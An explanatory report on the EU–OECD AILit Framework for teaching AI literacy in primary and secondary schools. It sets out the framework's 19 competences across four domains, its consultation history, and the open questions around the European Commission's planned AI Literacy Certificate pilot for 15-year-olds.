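# The EU–OECD AI literacy framework for schools and the student certificate planned on it

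## Who published the guidance and what the Commission announced

The European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) jointly published the AILit Framework. It sets out what primary and secondary pupils should know about artificial intelligence (AI) and be able to do with it. According to its abstract, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (the framework's full title) aims to provide a common account of desired outcomes for learners and guidance for the people who help them get there, inside and outside the classroom. In November 2026 the Commission announced that it would write learning outcomes and assessment guidance based on the framework. It also plans to pilot an AI Literacy Certificate for 15-year-olds from the 2027/28 school year.

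Neither the guidance nor the Commission's announcement requires schools to teach anything. National and regional authorities decide what pupils in the EU learn, so the plan's success depends largely on them.

### Who decides what schools teach

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and manages EU spending. In education it mostly funds cooperation, for instance through the exchange and partnership programme Erasmus+. The OECD is an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects comparable data on its member countries and advises their governments. It cannot make law for schools. Its best-known work in education is PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science.

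CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly called Code.org, helped the two organisations by handling project management, research, drafting and feedback, according to the acknowledgements in the German edition, *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (OECD and European Union, 2026). The Commission contributed money and expertise. Members of the expert group came from universities, public research institutes, education non-profits and, until March 2025, the computer maker Lenovo.

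Member states are responsible for the content of teaching. Articles 165 (education in general) and 166 (vocational training) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union let the EU support and supplement what national governments do, but rule out harmonising national laws, so the EU cannot pass a directive that requires schools to teach AI literacy. The Commission restated this division of powers on 24 November 2026 in the preamble to its *Recommendation for a Council Recommendation on human capital in the European Union* (2026), where it describes its own role as supporting quality education, encouraging states to cooperate and helping them learn from one another. In some countries the power is held below the national level, as in Germany, where the states run their own school systems, and Belgium, where the language communities do.

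That leaves the EU with persuasion and funding. The Commission can publish guidance, fund pilots, and propose recommendations to the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet and vote. Such recommendations are non-binding and need the member states' approval, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils sweeping reforms as student skills and teacher numbers decline* (2026) explains. The Council can also adopt conclusions, which record political agreement among ministers but create no legal duty. A government could decline to use the AILit Framework and keep its schools out of the certificate pilot without breaking any EU rule.

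### From the draft to the package

The Commission and the OECD launched a draft online on 22 May 2025, according to the European Commission's event page, *Empowering learners for the age of AI* (2025). Rowe (2026) reports in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, an article on the project's website, that more than 2,000 people from over 100 countries then commented on the draft, including teachers, policymakers, researchers and people from non-governmental organisations. The revised text gives teachers more classroom material.

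The PISA Governing Board, the group of government representatives that oversees the test, approved the text for the OECD on 8 April 2026. The board was involved because the OECD is also drawing on the framework for an assessment of media and AI literacy in PISA 2029.

The public launch followed on 18 June 2026 in Brussels, at an event for about 150 policymakers, educators and other specialists. In the European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*, the Commission names four obstacles that it hopes the framework will help to remove:

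- schools and ministries share no definition of AI literacy
- education systems put it into practice unevenly
- misconceptions about AI are common
- few people understand which ways of teaching with AI work.

Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president for social rights and skills, called AI literacy "a foundational competence for our young people" (European Commission, *Commission presents AI Literacy Framework with the OECD to prepare learners*, 2026). In the same announcement, the Commission promised an education package later in the year. On 30 July it asked the public to submit evidence by 8 September to shape the package (European Commission, *Commission launches Call for Evidence on new Education Package*, 2026). The call covered basic skills, the teaching profession and digital education infrastructure.

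The Commission presented the Education and Skills Package on 5 November 2026. Most of it concerns problems other than AI literacy. According to an EU analysis of the PISA 2025 results reported by The Brussels Times, 25.9% of 15-year-olds underachieve in science, 31.3% in reading and 33.9% in mathematics. "One in three of our 15-year-olds struggles with reading and mathematics," Mînzatu said at the presentation, as quoted in EUbusiness' *EU education and skills package to tackle declining basic skills* (2026). The package's first priority is to reverse the decline in basic skills. It also covers teacher shortages and vocational training, and includes AI literacy in a fourth strand on digital tools. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's statement, published in Spanish in CDE Almería's *La Comisión impulsa un paquete para mejorar las capacidades básicas* (2026), likewise lists literacy,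 mathematics, science, digital and citizenship education before the skills children need to navigate AI safely.

Within the digital strand, the Commission promises "age-appropriate reference learning outcomes and assessment guidance for AI literacy", as quoted by EUbusiness, and explicitly bases both on the AILit Framework. The same commitment includes the certificate pilot. Euronews' *EU plans to deliver 'AI literacy' certificates to students* (2026) adds that successful 15-year-olds would receive the certificate. These plans accompany a proposed pledge on healthy screen use and a consortium of eight founding member states, set up on 3 November, which will pool resources for digital and AI services in schools.

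Xinhua's *EU unveils education package to tackle declining skills, teacher shortages* (2026) reports that the package contains two proposed Council recommendations, one on basic skills and one on the teaching profession, and that both still await adoption. Press accounts list the learning outcomes and the certificate separately, as work the Commission will do itself. If they are right, the Commission can start on them without waiting for ministers to vote. It still needs schools to take part in a pilot, and schools answer to national or regional authorities.

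### What the education ministers asked for

Ministers had already addressed AI in schools once that year. On 11 May 2026 they adopted conclusions on keeping teachers at the centre of learning, which called on member states to strengthen teachers' AI skills and promote AI tools with clear pedagogical value, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries set out conditions for proper use of AI in education*.

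The conclusions of 19 November 2026 are broader, covering "citizens at all stages of life", in the words of the Council of the EU's press release, *Equipping Europeans for the age of AI* (2026). The fullest account is EUbusiness' *EU calls on states to equip citizens for the age of AI* (2026). The main request for schools is that member states use existing EU frameworks and guidelines when they write or update curricula, learning programmes and assessment methods. Ministers also want teachers to develop AI literacy in their initial training and throughout their careers, partly through networks in which they learn from colleagues. They ask member states to support safe and ethical use of AI in education, protect human agency and keep inequalities from widening. For adults, they want universities and vocational providers to update their courses, and workers to have access to advanced AI training.

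Neither EUbusiness nor The Brussels Times' *EU calls for AI literacy at every level of education and work* (2026) reports that the Council's conclusions name the AILit Framework, and neither mentions the certificate. Both report that the Council asked the Commission to work on AI literacy frameworks "beyond primary and secondary education". That request makes little sense unless ministers think those two levels are already covered, most likely by the AILit Framework. The phrase about existing EU frameworks would also include it. This amounts to indirect support for the framework, two weeks after the Commission's announcement, but it doesn't show what ministers think of certifying 15-year-olds.

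### What counts as AI, and as AI literacy

The framework takes its definition of AI from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Under that definition, an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and works out from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. The definition is deliberately broad and covers much more than chatbots.

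Predictive AI finds patterns in existing data and estimates what is likely to come next. For example, developers train a spam filter on messages that people have already sorted, and the filter then scores each new message by how closely it resembles spam. Recommendation systems and learning software that picks a pupil's next exercise work similarly. Because such systems can influence decisions about pupils, the OECD and European Union ask educators to interpret the predictions carefully and question whether they are fair.

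Generative AI produces new material, such as text, images or computer code, in response to a user's request. *Friend or foe?* (2026), a European Commission publication on generative AI in education, contrasts it with older systems built mainly to classify information, recognise patterns or make predictions. The two kinds of system overlap technically, since a chatbot also works by predicting which piece of text should come next, but they differ in what the user receives. A finished essay looks original although it rests on training data and the user's request, which raises questions of authenticity, copyright and ownership that a spam filter does not.

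The framework defines AI literacy as the "technical knowledge, durable skills, and future-ready attitudes" that people need to thrive in a world influenced by AI. It enables learners to engage with AI, create with it, manage it and shape it (the framework's four domains) while critically evaluating its benefits, risks and ethical implications. TeachAI's *Do Our Students Have the Knowledge and Skills that Matter* shows that the draft had "design" where the final version has "shape". The definition treats attitudes as equal to knowledge, which will make AI literacy harder to assess.

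The framework also distinguishes AI literacy from the ability to use AI tools. According to the OECD and European Union, merely interacting with these tools neither builds nor requires the knowledge and skills that the framework describes. A pupil can use a chatbot every day without knowing why it makes things up. The framework therefore includes activities that teach AI concepts without using AI tools.

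This warning matters because many teenagers already use AI. The framework cites a 2025 survey by Google, which sells AI tools, and Livity. In it, 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 and 96% of those aged 16 to 18 used AI tools for learning and creative tasks at least a few times a week. The European Commission's launch page gives a lower figure, saying that 68% of teenagers use AI. These figures measure use, not AI literacy as the framework defines it, so they do not show that schools have less to teach.

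### How it fits with other EU guidance and the AI Act

The Commission presents the framework as a complement to several existing texts, three of which are easy to confuse with it.

The Commission first issued its ethical guidelines for educators in 2022 and updated them in 2026. They help teachers use AI responsibly, whereas the AILit Framework describes what pupils should learn about it. The 2022 edition explained in non-technical language how schools use AI and data, and offered questions for teachers to ask before adopting a system, such as whether a person stays in charge of decisions about pupils.

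DigComp 3.0, by Cosgrove and Cachia, is the 2025 edition of the European Digital Competence Framework. It covers digital competence for citizens in general, from finding and judging information to online safety and problem-solving, and AI is one of its many themes. Romina Cachia, of the Commission's Joint Research Centre, was also a member of the AILit expert group. A separate framework for educators, DigCompEdu, is being updated.

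As adopted in 2024, Article 4 of the AI Act legally requires organisations that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures, as far as they can, so that their staff and others who operate the systems on their behalf have sufficient AI literacy. A school that uses AI in its own work can count as a deployer, and would then have this duty towards its teachers. Article 4 does not require anyone to teach AI literacy to pupils.

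The framework is non-binding, and the OECD and European Union state that they do not intend it as guidance on enforcing the AI Act. A school or software company therefore cannot cite the 19 competences as an official standard for compliance with Article 4, and a regulator cannot hold a school to them. The framework encourages ministries and teachers to adapt the content to their own pupils and subjects.

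## The nineteen competences and how they are built

In the framework, a competence is something a pupil should be able to do, such as judging whether an AI tool's answer is good enough to use. The final version has 19 competences, with seven under Engage with AI and four each under Create with AI, Manage AI and Shape AI. Each competence has learner expectations at basic, intermediate and advanced levels, with one classroom task for each level, making 57 tasks in all.

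The OECD and European Union wrote the competences for use across subjects, so a history or mathematics teacher can take one up without a separate AI course. They accept that teachers cannot treat everything in equal depth and leave the choice of emphasis to them. The interactive AILit Framework, a web version in English, lets teachers search for the competences that suit their class. In shortened wording, and with one task for each, the 19 are:

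| Competence | What pupils learn to do | One of the classroom tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Engage 1 | Recognise where AI is at work and how it influences people | Sort devices and apps into "AI" and "not AI" |
| Engage 2 | Explain how AI systems work in wording that corrects misconceptions | Make a poster, video or podcast about a myth that classmates believe |
| Engage 3 | Judge whether to accept, revise or reject an AI output | Compare an AI tool's maths solution with the method taught in class |
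| Engage 4 | Examine how predictive AI's recommendations can widen or narrow a person's view | Compare a music app's suggestions with their own favourite songs |
| Engage 5 | Compare AI systems' use of energy and natural resources | Explain how training a large model compares with a household's energy use |
| Engage 6 | Explain how AI can amplify biases in society | Find out why facial recognition works better for some groups than others |
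| Engage 7 | Analyse how well a use of AI fits ethical principles and human values | Weigh discounts based on browsing history against the risk to privacy |
| Create 1 | Use AI to find new angles on their own ideas | Brainstorm alone, then compare the results with AI suggestions |
| Create 2 | Use several kinds of AI to picture, prototype and combine ideas | Generate activities and visual styles for a new school club |
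| Create 3 | Direct generative AI to get feedback, improve work and reflect | Mark which changes to an essay came from AI and which from themselves |
| Create 4 | Analyse how AI can protect or violate authenticity and intellectual property | Discuss AI music that imitates a famous artist |
| Manage 1 | Decide whether a task calls for AI at all | Walk to a corner of the room labelled for AI, human or AI-supported work |
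| Manage 2 | Choose the kind of AI system that suits a task | Direct a classmate, playing a robot, to sort pictures of rubbish |
| Manage 3 | Break a problem into parts and decide where AI should automate or assist | Make the same product twice, with and without AI |
| Manage 4 | Monitor the use of AI while solving a problem | Discuss when a person should override a self-driving car |
| Shape 1 | Investigate what an AI system is for, whom it serves and where it falls short | Work out who gains and who loses when a navigation app redirects traffic |
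| Shape 2 | Evaluate AI systems with criteria, test cases and user feedback | Define what would make a music recommender successful |
| Shape 3 | Design AI systems with attention to the data behind them | Decide what data would train a tool that sorts recycling |
| Shape 4 | Improve AI systems for human well-being and the benefit of society | Design or modify a model that warns people with asthma of health risks |

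### What the domains cover

The Engage with AI domain is about noticing and judging AI. In most tasks, pupils study examples or outputs that the teacher has chosen, and they rarely operate an AI tool.

Engage 1 is harder than it looks because AI often works in the background of other products. A smart-home device may follow fixed rules or learn from its owner's habits, and the owner may see no difference. By the advanced level, pupils examine screenshots of chatbots and apps for features meant to persuade rather than inform, such as "streak" counts, which reward people for coming back every day, and replies that agree with the user too readily.

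Engage 4 deals with recommendations. Pupils first choose films for a favourite character from a book and justify each choice from the text. They then compare their method with how AI systems use data about a person to predict what that person will like. Later tasks cover how a feed that keeps confirming someone's tastes can narrow what that person sees, and at the advanced level pupils discuss how this might affect voting.

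In Engage 6, pupils start with simple data about a person, such as height or favourite colour, and identify what the data leave out. Next they look at how skewed data or design choices produce unfair results for certain groups. At the advanced level they consider whose interests a system serves and how bias may be intentional, since companies and institutions can build AI to influence opportunities or public opinion in their own favour.

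Pupils use AI tools much more in Create with AI. The tasks still protect the pupil's own idea, often by having pupils start with it. For a class debate, for instance, pupils write their own arguments before the teacher shows them AI-generated counterarguments. Create 3 includes the basics of prompting. Pupils compare two requests for feedback on the same idea and explain why one drew a more useful reply. The title of Create 4 covers both protecting and violating intellectual property, but its tasks deal almost entirely with copying, credit and originality, and none has pupils use AI to protect a creator's work.

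Manage AI is about dividing work between people and machines. Manage 2 is its most technical competence, because it depends on the difference between rule-based systems, where a person writes the criteria in advance, and machine learning, where the system derives patterns from examples. Pupils act out a rule-based system by giving a "robot" classmate rules for sorting rubbish, then show the robot pictures that fit none of the rules and watch what happens. Afterwards they discuss how patterns in collected data could improve the sorting.

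Manage 1 and Manage 3 overlap. Manage 1 covers whether to use AI for a task, and Manage 3 covers which parts of a problem to hand over to AI. But in the advanced task for Manage 1, pupils also split essay writing into steps and decide which steps need their own voice and reasoning.

In Shape AI, pupils look at how people build AI systems and could improve them. Much of this requires no programming. Shape 1 begins with model cards, short documents that describe how a system works, what data its developers used, its purpose and its limitations. The most demanding task is in Shape 4, where teams work on the asthma warning model. They decide which data to include, how the model should generate predictions and how alerts should reach people, then test and refine the result. Even here, the OECD and European Union do not expect pupils to develop or deploy commercial products.

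### Why Shape AI comes last

The framework's diagram puts Engage at the base, Create and Manage side by side above it, and Shape at the top. Pupils first learn to recognise AI and judge its outputs. They can then use it for their own ideas and delegate tasks to it, which the OECD and European Union regard as parallel activities. Shape draws on the other three domains, and the OECD and European Union consider it feasible once pupils have the competences in those domains.

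In an example from Shape 4, pupils consider a tool that predicts which library books will be most in demand and suggest ways to improve it. A pupil who does not know that recommendations can narrow what people see (Engage 4), or that data leave things out (Engage 6), has little basis for suggesting improvements. The pupil also needs some idea of when a prediction is useful to a librarian and when the librarian should decide without one (Manage AI).

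The position also has a practical reason. Shape AI may take extra time and support, and schools may need help from computer science teachers or outside partners. The OECD and European Union encourage such partnerships where a school lacks its own technical equipment or teaching. Schools with few computer science teachers will probably find this domain the hardest to offer.

The order is still only a suggestion. The AILit Framework website describes it as "a potential learning approach", and a strict sequence would make little sense at the basic level. In Shape 1, pupils identify what different AI systems are designed to do. In Manage 1, they identify AI systems and the tasks these support, which is nearly the same thing. A young class could do both in one lesson. The case for leaving Shape AI until last is much stronger at the advanced level.

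### Knowledge, skills and attitudes

Each competence combines items from three lists. The knowledge list has 17 statements in four categories:

- what AI is: systems that process data with algorithms and statistics, come in many types, and need energy, minerals and water (five statements)
- how AI reflects human choices: people design the algorithms, select and label the data, and can increase or reduce bias (five statements)
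- what AI can and cannot do: the same input may produce different outputs, for example, and convincing content may be false (four statements)
- AI's role in society: AI influences everyday decisions, and responsible design requires fairness, transparency and respect for privacy (three statements).

The technical statements in these lists draw partly on AI4K12, an American initiative that sums up AI for schools in five "big ideas". The emphasis on lasting skills and attitudes comes partly from aiEDU, another American project.

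The seven skills are ordinary human ones applied to AI: collaboration, communication, computational thinking, creativity, critical thinking, problem solving, and self and social awareness. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into parts and wording instructions so that a computer system can help solve it. Self and social awareness means noticing how AI affects one's own decisions, relationships and community. It includes avoiding uses that harm others, such as cyberbullying and deepfakes.

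The six attitudes are adaptable, curious, empathetic, innovative, reflective and responsible. Responsible pupils accept that they are accountable for their choices about AI and for any unintended effects. Adaptable pupils respond to a poor output by rethinking the problem or the request.

Create 3, on using AI for feedback, is an example of how a competence combines knowledge, skills and attitudes. It draws on the knowledge that the same input can lead to different outputs and that AI systems can collect data while people use them. Its skills are creativity and computational thinking, and its attitudes are being innovative and being adaptable. A pupil who has learned this would try a request more than once and think before typing in anything personal.

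For other competences the links are looser. In the interactive version, "responsible" is listed with 13 of the 19 competences, and self and social awareness with nine. Critical thinking, which the OECD and European Union stress throughout their text, is listed with only three, all in Engage with AI. One knowledge statement, on transparency, has no competence attached. Its point is that people can explain how some algorithms reach their results, but that this is difficult or impossible with other algorithms. Someone writing learning outcomes from the competences alone could easily miss this statement.

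The two English versions also differ. In the PDF, Create 1 has the same knowledge, skills and attitudes as Engage 7, and Create 4 has the same as Create 2. The interactive version links Create 1 to creativity and Create 4 to the origins of training data, which fits both far better. The duplicates in the PDF look like copying errors, and the Commission should resolve the differences before it builds on the text.

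### Three levels without ages

The learner expectations describe progress within each competence. At the basic level, pupils mostly recognise or identify something. At the intermediate level they compare, explain or check, and at the advanced level they evaluate, justify or design. A report on AI literacy by ETS, an American testing organisation, guided these progressions.

None of the levels corresponds to an age or school year. The OECD and European Union explain that pupils begin with different knowledge and experience of AI, so teachers should start from what each pupil already knows and has experienced. A 15-year-old who has never considered how a social media feed works may start at the basic level, while some advanced tasks would suit much younger children. In the advanced task for Shape 3, pupils vote on a class pet, draw a bar chart and compare the result with surveys of their year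 group and the whole school. They discuss how larger and more varied data change the outcome, and what an AI system trained on each dataset might recommend.

This flexibility helps teachers plan lessons, and the OECD and European Union encourage them to derive their own assessment categories from the levels. The flexibility also means that the framework does not set out what pupils should have achieved by the end of primary school or by age 15, so the Commission's reference learning outcomes will have to do that.

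The sample lessons published alongside the framework do give ages. The AILit Framework's *What is an AI Literacy Exemplar?* presents a lesson of about 60 to 120 minutes for pupils aged 12 to 16, who use generative AI to communicate scientific ideas and check the results for accuracy. The lesson covers Engage 3, Create 2 and Create 3. Its age range is too wide to show what a typical 15-year-old should be able to do.

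#### Engage 3, from basic to advanced

The competence "Evaluate whether AI outputs should be accepted, revised or rejected" shows what changes from level to level. It draws on two knowledge statements, one about what AI lacks and one about how hard it can be to tell fact from fabrication in AI-generated content. Its skill is critical thinking, and its attitude is "responsible".

At the basic level, pupils understand why they should check AI outputs and recognise how they could do so. They compare an AI tool's solution to a maths problem, and its explanation, with the procedure their teacher has already shown them. Many problems have more than one valid method, so a difference does not prove that the AI is wrong. The comparison can also start a discussion about what makes a solution correct.

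At the intermediate level, pupils have to find the standard for judging the AI's output themselves. Small groups plan a tourist's visit to their home town, and the teacher gives them AI-generated restaurant recommendations. The pupils check other sources to see whether a recommendation is outdated, inaccurate or a "hallucination" (made up by the AI). They then use their own knowledge of the town to decide whether a visitor would enjoy the place, since an accurate recommendation can still be a poor choice for this tourist.

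Advanced pupils must also justify their decision. The teacher presents several AI-generated interpretations of a historical event, and pupils check them against trusted primary or secondary sources. They then argue for the one they would include in a final report. Looking up a fact is no longer enough to decide, because the sources may disagree, and two interpretations may both be accurate but stress different causes.

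Each step requires more knowledge of both the subject and AI. Pupils who have not understood the maths procedure cannot compare anything with it, and weak readers will struggle with historical sources. None of the three tasks has pupils revise an output, although revision is one of the options in the competence. Pupils practise revision elsewhere, for instance in Manage 4, where they learn when to redirect an AI system and when to improve its output themselves.

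### What pupils learn about AI as fact

The framework briefly describes AI at the basic level of Engage 2, where pupils should know that AI is a non-human tool that produces outputs from patterns in data and lacks real context or understanding. In class, the teacher introduces common phrases such as "AI thinks" and "AI understands". Pupils decide which are misleading, then look for more accurate ones. By the advanced level, they explain different AI systems without attributing human traits to them and consider how a friendly or human-like design affects people's trust.

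The knowledge statements add detail. One covers the role of probabilities in generative AI, and another is that bias is present in all AI systems and can reflect prejudices in society.

In a separate box on the mistake of treating AI as human, the OECD and European Union state that AI systems work without consciousness, understanding or intention and cannot form authentic relationships. They cite a survey by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, in which 72% of the US teenagers surveyed had used "AI companions", tools built for personal conversation. Some had chosen an AI tool over a person for a serious conversation. The concern is that a teenager who believes a chatbot understands and cares may trust its advice too much or tell it too much.

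These statements do not all have the same standing. Specialists broadly accept the technical description of language models as working with probabilities and learning from data. The claim that AI merely simulates critical thinking and originality is harder to establish, because it depends on what those words mean and the works cited for it, from 2016 to 2023, are old for this field. Critics contest this part of the description. The list also includes recommendations, such as that society should audit and regulate AI systems. A pupil could understand AI very well and disagree with them, which would make the pupil's answer difficult to mark.

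Other parts of the framework do not always follow the advice in Engage 2. The subtitle of Create with AI refers to using AI "as a creative partner", and the skill of collaboration covers work with AI systems as well as with classmates. Both make AI sound more like a colleague than a tool.

### Deciding not to use AI

Rowe says that refusing AI or limiting its use can be a responsible and informed choice. Several competences give pupils a chance to make that choice. In Manage 1, pupils hear a list of everyday tasks and for each one walk to a corner of the room marked "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure". They defend their choice to classmates and may change corners if persuaded. In Manage 3, they classify problems, including comforting a friend, and discuss whether AI is always necessary to reach a goal. Create 4 lists avoiding AI as an option for a creative task, alongside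 asking permission and giving credit.

A pupil may refuse to use AI because it is unreliable or inefficient for the job, because it conflicts with the pupil's aims, or because the task needs human judgement. The OECD and European Union also want users to consider whether an alternative would use fewer resources.

All of this treats refusal as a decision about one task at a time. The framework offers less to a pupil or parent who objects to generative AI altogether. At the basic level of Create 2, pupils use AI to generate an image, story or model, so a pupil who declines all such tools cannot meet that expectation as written. Refusing AI that works in the background, such as the system that ranks a social media feed, is also harder than deciding not to open a chatbot.

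### From the draft to the final version

The draft of May 2025 had 22 competences, and some descriptions still follow it. *AILit Framework* (Romano, 2026), an EU web page updated the day after the final version came out, lists 22 competences and a fourth domain called "designing AI". Both details come from the draft.

"Shape" covers more than "design". Of the four competences in that domain, only Shape 3 begins with designing a system, while the others concern investigating, evaluating and improving one. In the consultation, many people also wanted pupils and teachers to help decide what AI becomes instead of only consuming it. The new name suits that request, but it is unclear whether the request led to the change.

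The other main changes were the three levels, more classroom guidance, and more material on well-being and self-regulation. All of these respond to comments from the consultation, which ran from May to October 2025. *From Draft to Dialogue* (Finnegan, 2025) reports more than 800 replies to an online survey, from 97 countries, and more than 1,200 participants in over 50 online and in-person sessions, which together account for the total of over 2,000 people. The official count of countries exceeds 100, perhaps because some were represented only outside the survey.

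Finnegan reports that 84% of survey respondents thought the draft met a real need in education, 81% were likely or very likely to adopt it in their work, and 79% agreed that it successfully connected AI's technical features with its effects on society.

These figures are weak evidence about teachers in general. Anyone could answer the survey, and people interested in AI literacy were the most likely to find and finish it. The organisers recruited participants for the discussion groups through existing partnerships, although some people ran their own groups with a toolkit published alongside the draft. The drafting team analysed the feedback itself, and Finnegan was a member of that team at CodeAI. The percentages also concern the draft, and respondents who intended to adopt it may not go on to use it.

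Teachers gave 41% of the roughly 800 survey replies, and people who design learning materials or training gave 15%. Another 18% came from people outside the framework's intended audience, such as researchers, engineers and librarians. Only 3% (about 24 replies) came from young people, who are supposed to acquire the competences, and 1% (about eight) from parents or carers.

Governments and national organisations could also comment in other ways. Education ministries from 11 EU countries took part, including those of France, Poland and Spain, but Germany's and Italy's are not listed. According to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026), the Stifterverband, an association that supports education and research, coordinated a task force to gather feedback in Germany. It was also responsible for the German translation, which adapts some details. For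 example, the translation replaces a question about whether AI could help to detect plagiarism with one about checking whether social media posts are genuine.

Approval of the draft did not keep people from criticising it. Across the survey and the discussions, five requests came up repeatedly:

- more attention to how pupils reflect on their own thinking, notice manipulation, regulate their emotions and set limits on their use of AI
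- more practical experience through which pupils can influence AI, with attention to fairness and social justice
- more scepticism, because the draft gave too positive a picture of AI in pupils' lives
- more about the environmental costs of AI
- more help with putting the framework into practice, above all a description of how pupils progress.

The last request had the clearest result, since every competence now has three levels. The final text covers the environment in a competence, a knowledge statement and a separate explanatory box. It is less clear whether the text meets the call for scepticism. Pupils now learn to question a system's purpose and to decide against using it, but the text keeps the phrase "creative partner". The OECD and European Union acknowledge that they could not adopt every suggestion or produce a separate version for each audience.

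Most of the new material on well-being appears in the introduction and in the descriptions of skills and attitudes, where pupils consider how AI affects their mental health, for instance when they turn to a chatbot for emotional support. No competence is devoted to well-being, and none of the 57 learner expectations mentions emotional attachment to a chatbot or setting limits on one's own use. The closest is the advanced task in Engage 1, where pupils study how apps encourage people to keep using them. If the Commission derives its learning outcomes mainly from the competences, it could leave out well-being, which was one of the most common requests in the consultation.

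## How the certificate is meant to build on the framework

The Commission's announcement of 5 November 2026 describes the plan for AI literacy in one sentence. EUbusiness and CDE Almería (in Spanish) report the same commitments: learning outcomes and assessment guidance based on the AILit Framework, and a pilot certificate from the school year 2027/28.

That sentence refers only to "learners". The age of 15 comes from press reports such as Naharnet's *EU plans 'AI literacy' certificates for schoolchildren* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story. Euronews and Loupia's *L’Union européenne prépare un certificat sur l’IA pour les élèves* (2026) both report that pupils would have to succeed to receive the certificate. If so, attending a course will not be enough.

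The wording ties the learning outcomes and the assessment guidance to the framework, but not the certificate itself. The certificate will almost certainly rest on the framework indirectly, because it would be odd to write outcomes for AI literacy and then test pupils on something else. The outcomes are to be "age-appropriate", which suggests that they will cover several ages, and a ministry that does not want the certificate could still use them to plan what 10-year-olds learn.

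### From the 2030 Roadmap to the package

The difficulty of certifying digital skills was on the EU's agenda before this plan. Media and Learning (2025), an association for the use of media in education, published slides from a June 2025 event. The slides list the assessment and certification of digital skills as a "persisting" challenge, and AI literacy separately as an emerging topic. They also mention two coming Commission initiatives, one on AI in education and training and the other a "2030 Roadmap on the future of digital education and skills".

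In *2030 Roadmap on the future of digital education and skills*, a short briefing for the European Parliament, Binder reports that the Commission planned to propose this roadmap in the third quarter of 2026. The roadmap was meant to support existing EU plans on basic skills and on science and technology education. In April 2026, the European Commission (2026) described it as part of the coming Education Package.

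By the summer the title had changed, and the consultation document was the European Commission's *Call for evidence Education Package 2040 Roadmap* (2026). It describes falling attainment over the past 10 to 15 years in digital skills as well as in reading, mathematics and science. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, summarised the 2040 Roadmap as an effort to modernise digital learning while protecting human agency, inclusion and Europe's independence from foreign technology providers.

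It is unclear whether the 2040 Roadmap replaced the 2030 Roadmap or only took over some of its content. Xinhua's summary of the November package mentions neither roadmap. The certificate plan therefore belongs to the Education and Skills Package, and the earlier descriptions of the 2030 Roadmap add no detail about the certificate.

### What is still open

The announcement, as EUbusiness, CDE Almería and Naharnet report it, answers few of the questions that a head teacher or a parent would ask.

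| Detail | Reported so far | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 15-year-olds | Whether age or school year decides who can take part |
| Start | School year 2027/28 | The month, and how long the pilot lasts |
| Content | Learning outcomes based on the framework | Which competences, and to what standard |
| Participation | Nothing | Whether schools and pupils may decline |
| Countries | None named | Which governments will take part |
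| Tasks and marking | Nothing | Whether the Commission, national authorities, schools or a contractor will do this |
| Issuing body | Nothing | Whose name the certificate will carry |
| Cost | Nothing | How much the pilot will cost, and who pays |
| Recognition | Nothing | Whether schools, colleges or employers will take account of it |

The content is certainly undecided, because the Commission has yet to write the learning outcomes. The other points may already be settled, since press announcements are short and officials may have left details out of this one.

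None of the three reports says whether the certificate is voluntary or compulsory. It has to be voluntary for governments, since the EU has no power to impose it. Within a participating country, it depends on the ministry or region in charge, which could enter every school, invite schools to apply, or let individual pupils sign up. Pupils whose school has been entered may have little choice about taking part.

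The Commission says it will pilot the certificate, but another body might mark the work and sign the result. If schools did both, the pilot would be cheap to run, but it would depend on each teacher's judgement and add to their work. A national examination body would cost more but could apply one standard across the country. If the Commission ran the assessment centrally, it would need tasks and markers in up to 24 official languages.

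The pilot's first school year spans two EU budgets, which complicates its funding. The current seven-year budget ends in December 2027, a few months into that school year, and the next one covers the rest. EUbusiness mentions the next budget in connection with the European School Alliances, another part of the package, but not the certificate.

The schedule is also tight. A school year starting in September 2027 would begin ten months after the announcement, and by then the Commission would have to write the outcomes and the guidance, have tasks developed and translated, and find schools. The AILit Framework alone took almost 13 months to go from published draft to final text. The phrase "from the school year 2027/28" leaves some room, since an assessment in May or June 2028 would still keep the promise. But pupils should have a chance to learn the content before they are assessed, and their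 teachers will need the outcomes well before that.

### From a competence to a certificate

Teachers can plan lessons with the AILit Framework as it stands, choosing the competences and the level themselves. If each teacher also made those choices for the certificate, two pupils could hold the same certificate for different achievements. Somebody therefore has to choose the competences for the certificate, set a standard for 15-year-olds, write tasks and decide how good an answer must be to pass.

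Choosing which competences to test comes first because there are too many to test at once. With ten minutes for each of the 19, an assessment would last more than three hours. It could instead sample a few competences each year or leave some out permanently. If it left some out permanently, schools preparing pupils for it would have less reason to teach them.

After choosing the competences, the Commission will have to decide separately for each one which level to expect of 15-year-olds. It can't simply use the intermediate level throughout, because the levels are not equally hard from one competence to another. For example, the class-pet vote in Shape 3 and the competing historical interpretations in Engage 3 are both advanced tasks. The Commission would record its judgements in the reference learning outcomes.

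Engage 3, for example, is the competence on accepting, revising or rejecting what an AI system produces. An outcome for 15-year-olds might be that they can check a short AI-generated text against other sources and give reasons for keeping, correcting or discarding each claim. This illustrative wording is narrower than the competence, which also covers images, code and recommendations, but a teacher could tell from it what pupils have to do.

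Two teachers could still assess that outcome in very different ways. One might give pupils a printed text, while another lets them question a chatbot, which may give each pupil a different answer to check. One might accept a spoken explanation, while another requires a written one, which would disadvantage weak writers even if they had spotted every mistake. Assessment guidance needs to settle such matters and also deal with competences that leave little to mark. For example, when pupils walk to a corner of the room to show whether they think a task suits AI, the value lies mostly in the discussion that follows.

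Suppose pupils must use two reliable sources to check a chatbot's travel guide to a town, which makes ten factual claims, three of them false. A pupil who rejects all ten claims has caught every error but shown no judgement, so the marking scheme must also give credit for accepting true claims. Someone must then set the pass mark, deciding whether finding two of the three errors is enough and whether a pupil who wrongly rejects one true claim can still pass. The framework doesn't specify this because it is meant to describe progress, not to sort pupils into passes and fails.

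The certificate could report the result as a simple pass, as a level, or separately for each domain. A simple pass is the easiest for an employer to read, though it would hide the difference between a pupil who can check facts but knows little about how AI works and one with the opposite strengths.

### Mînzatu's four aims and the competences

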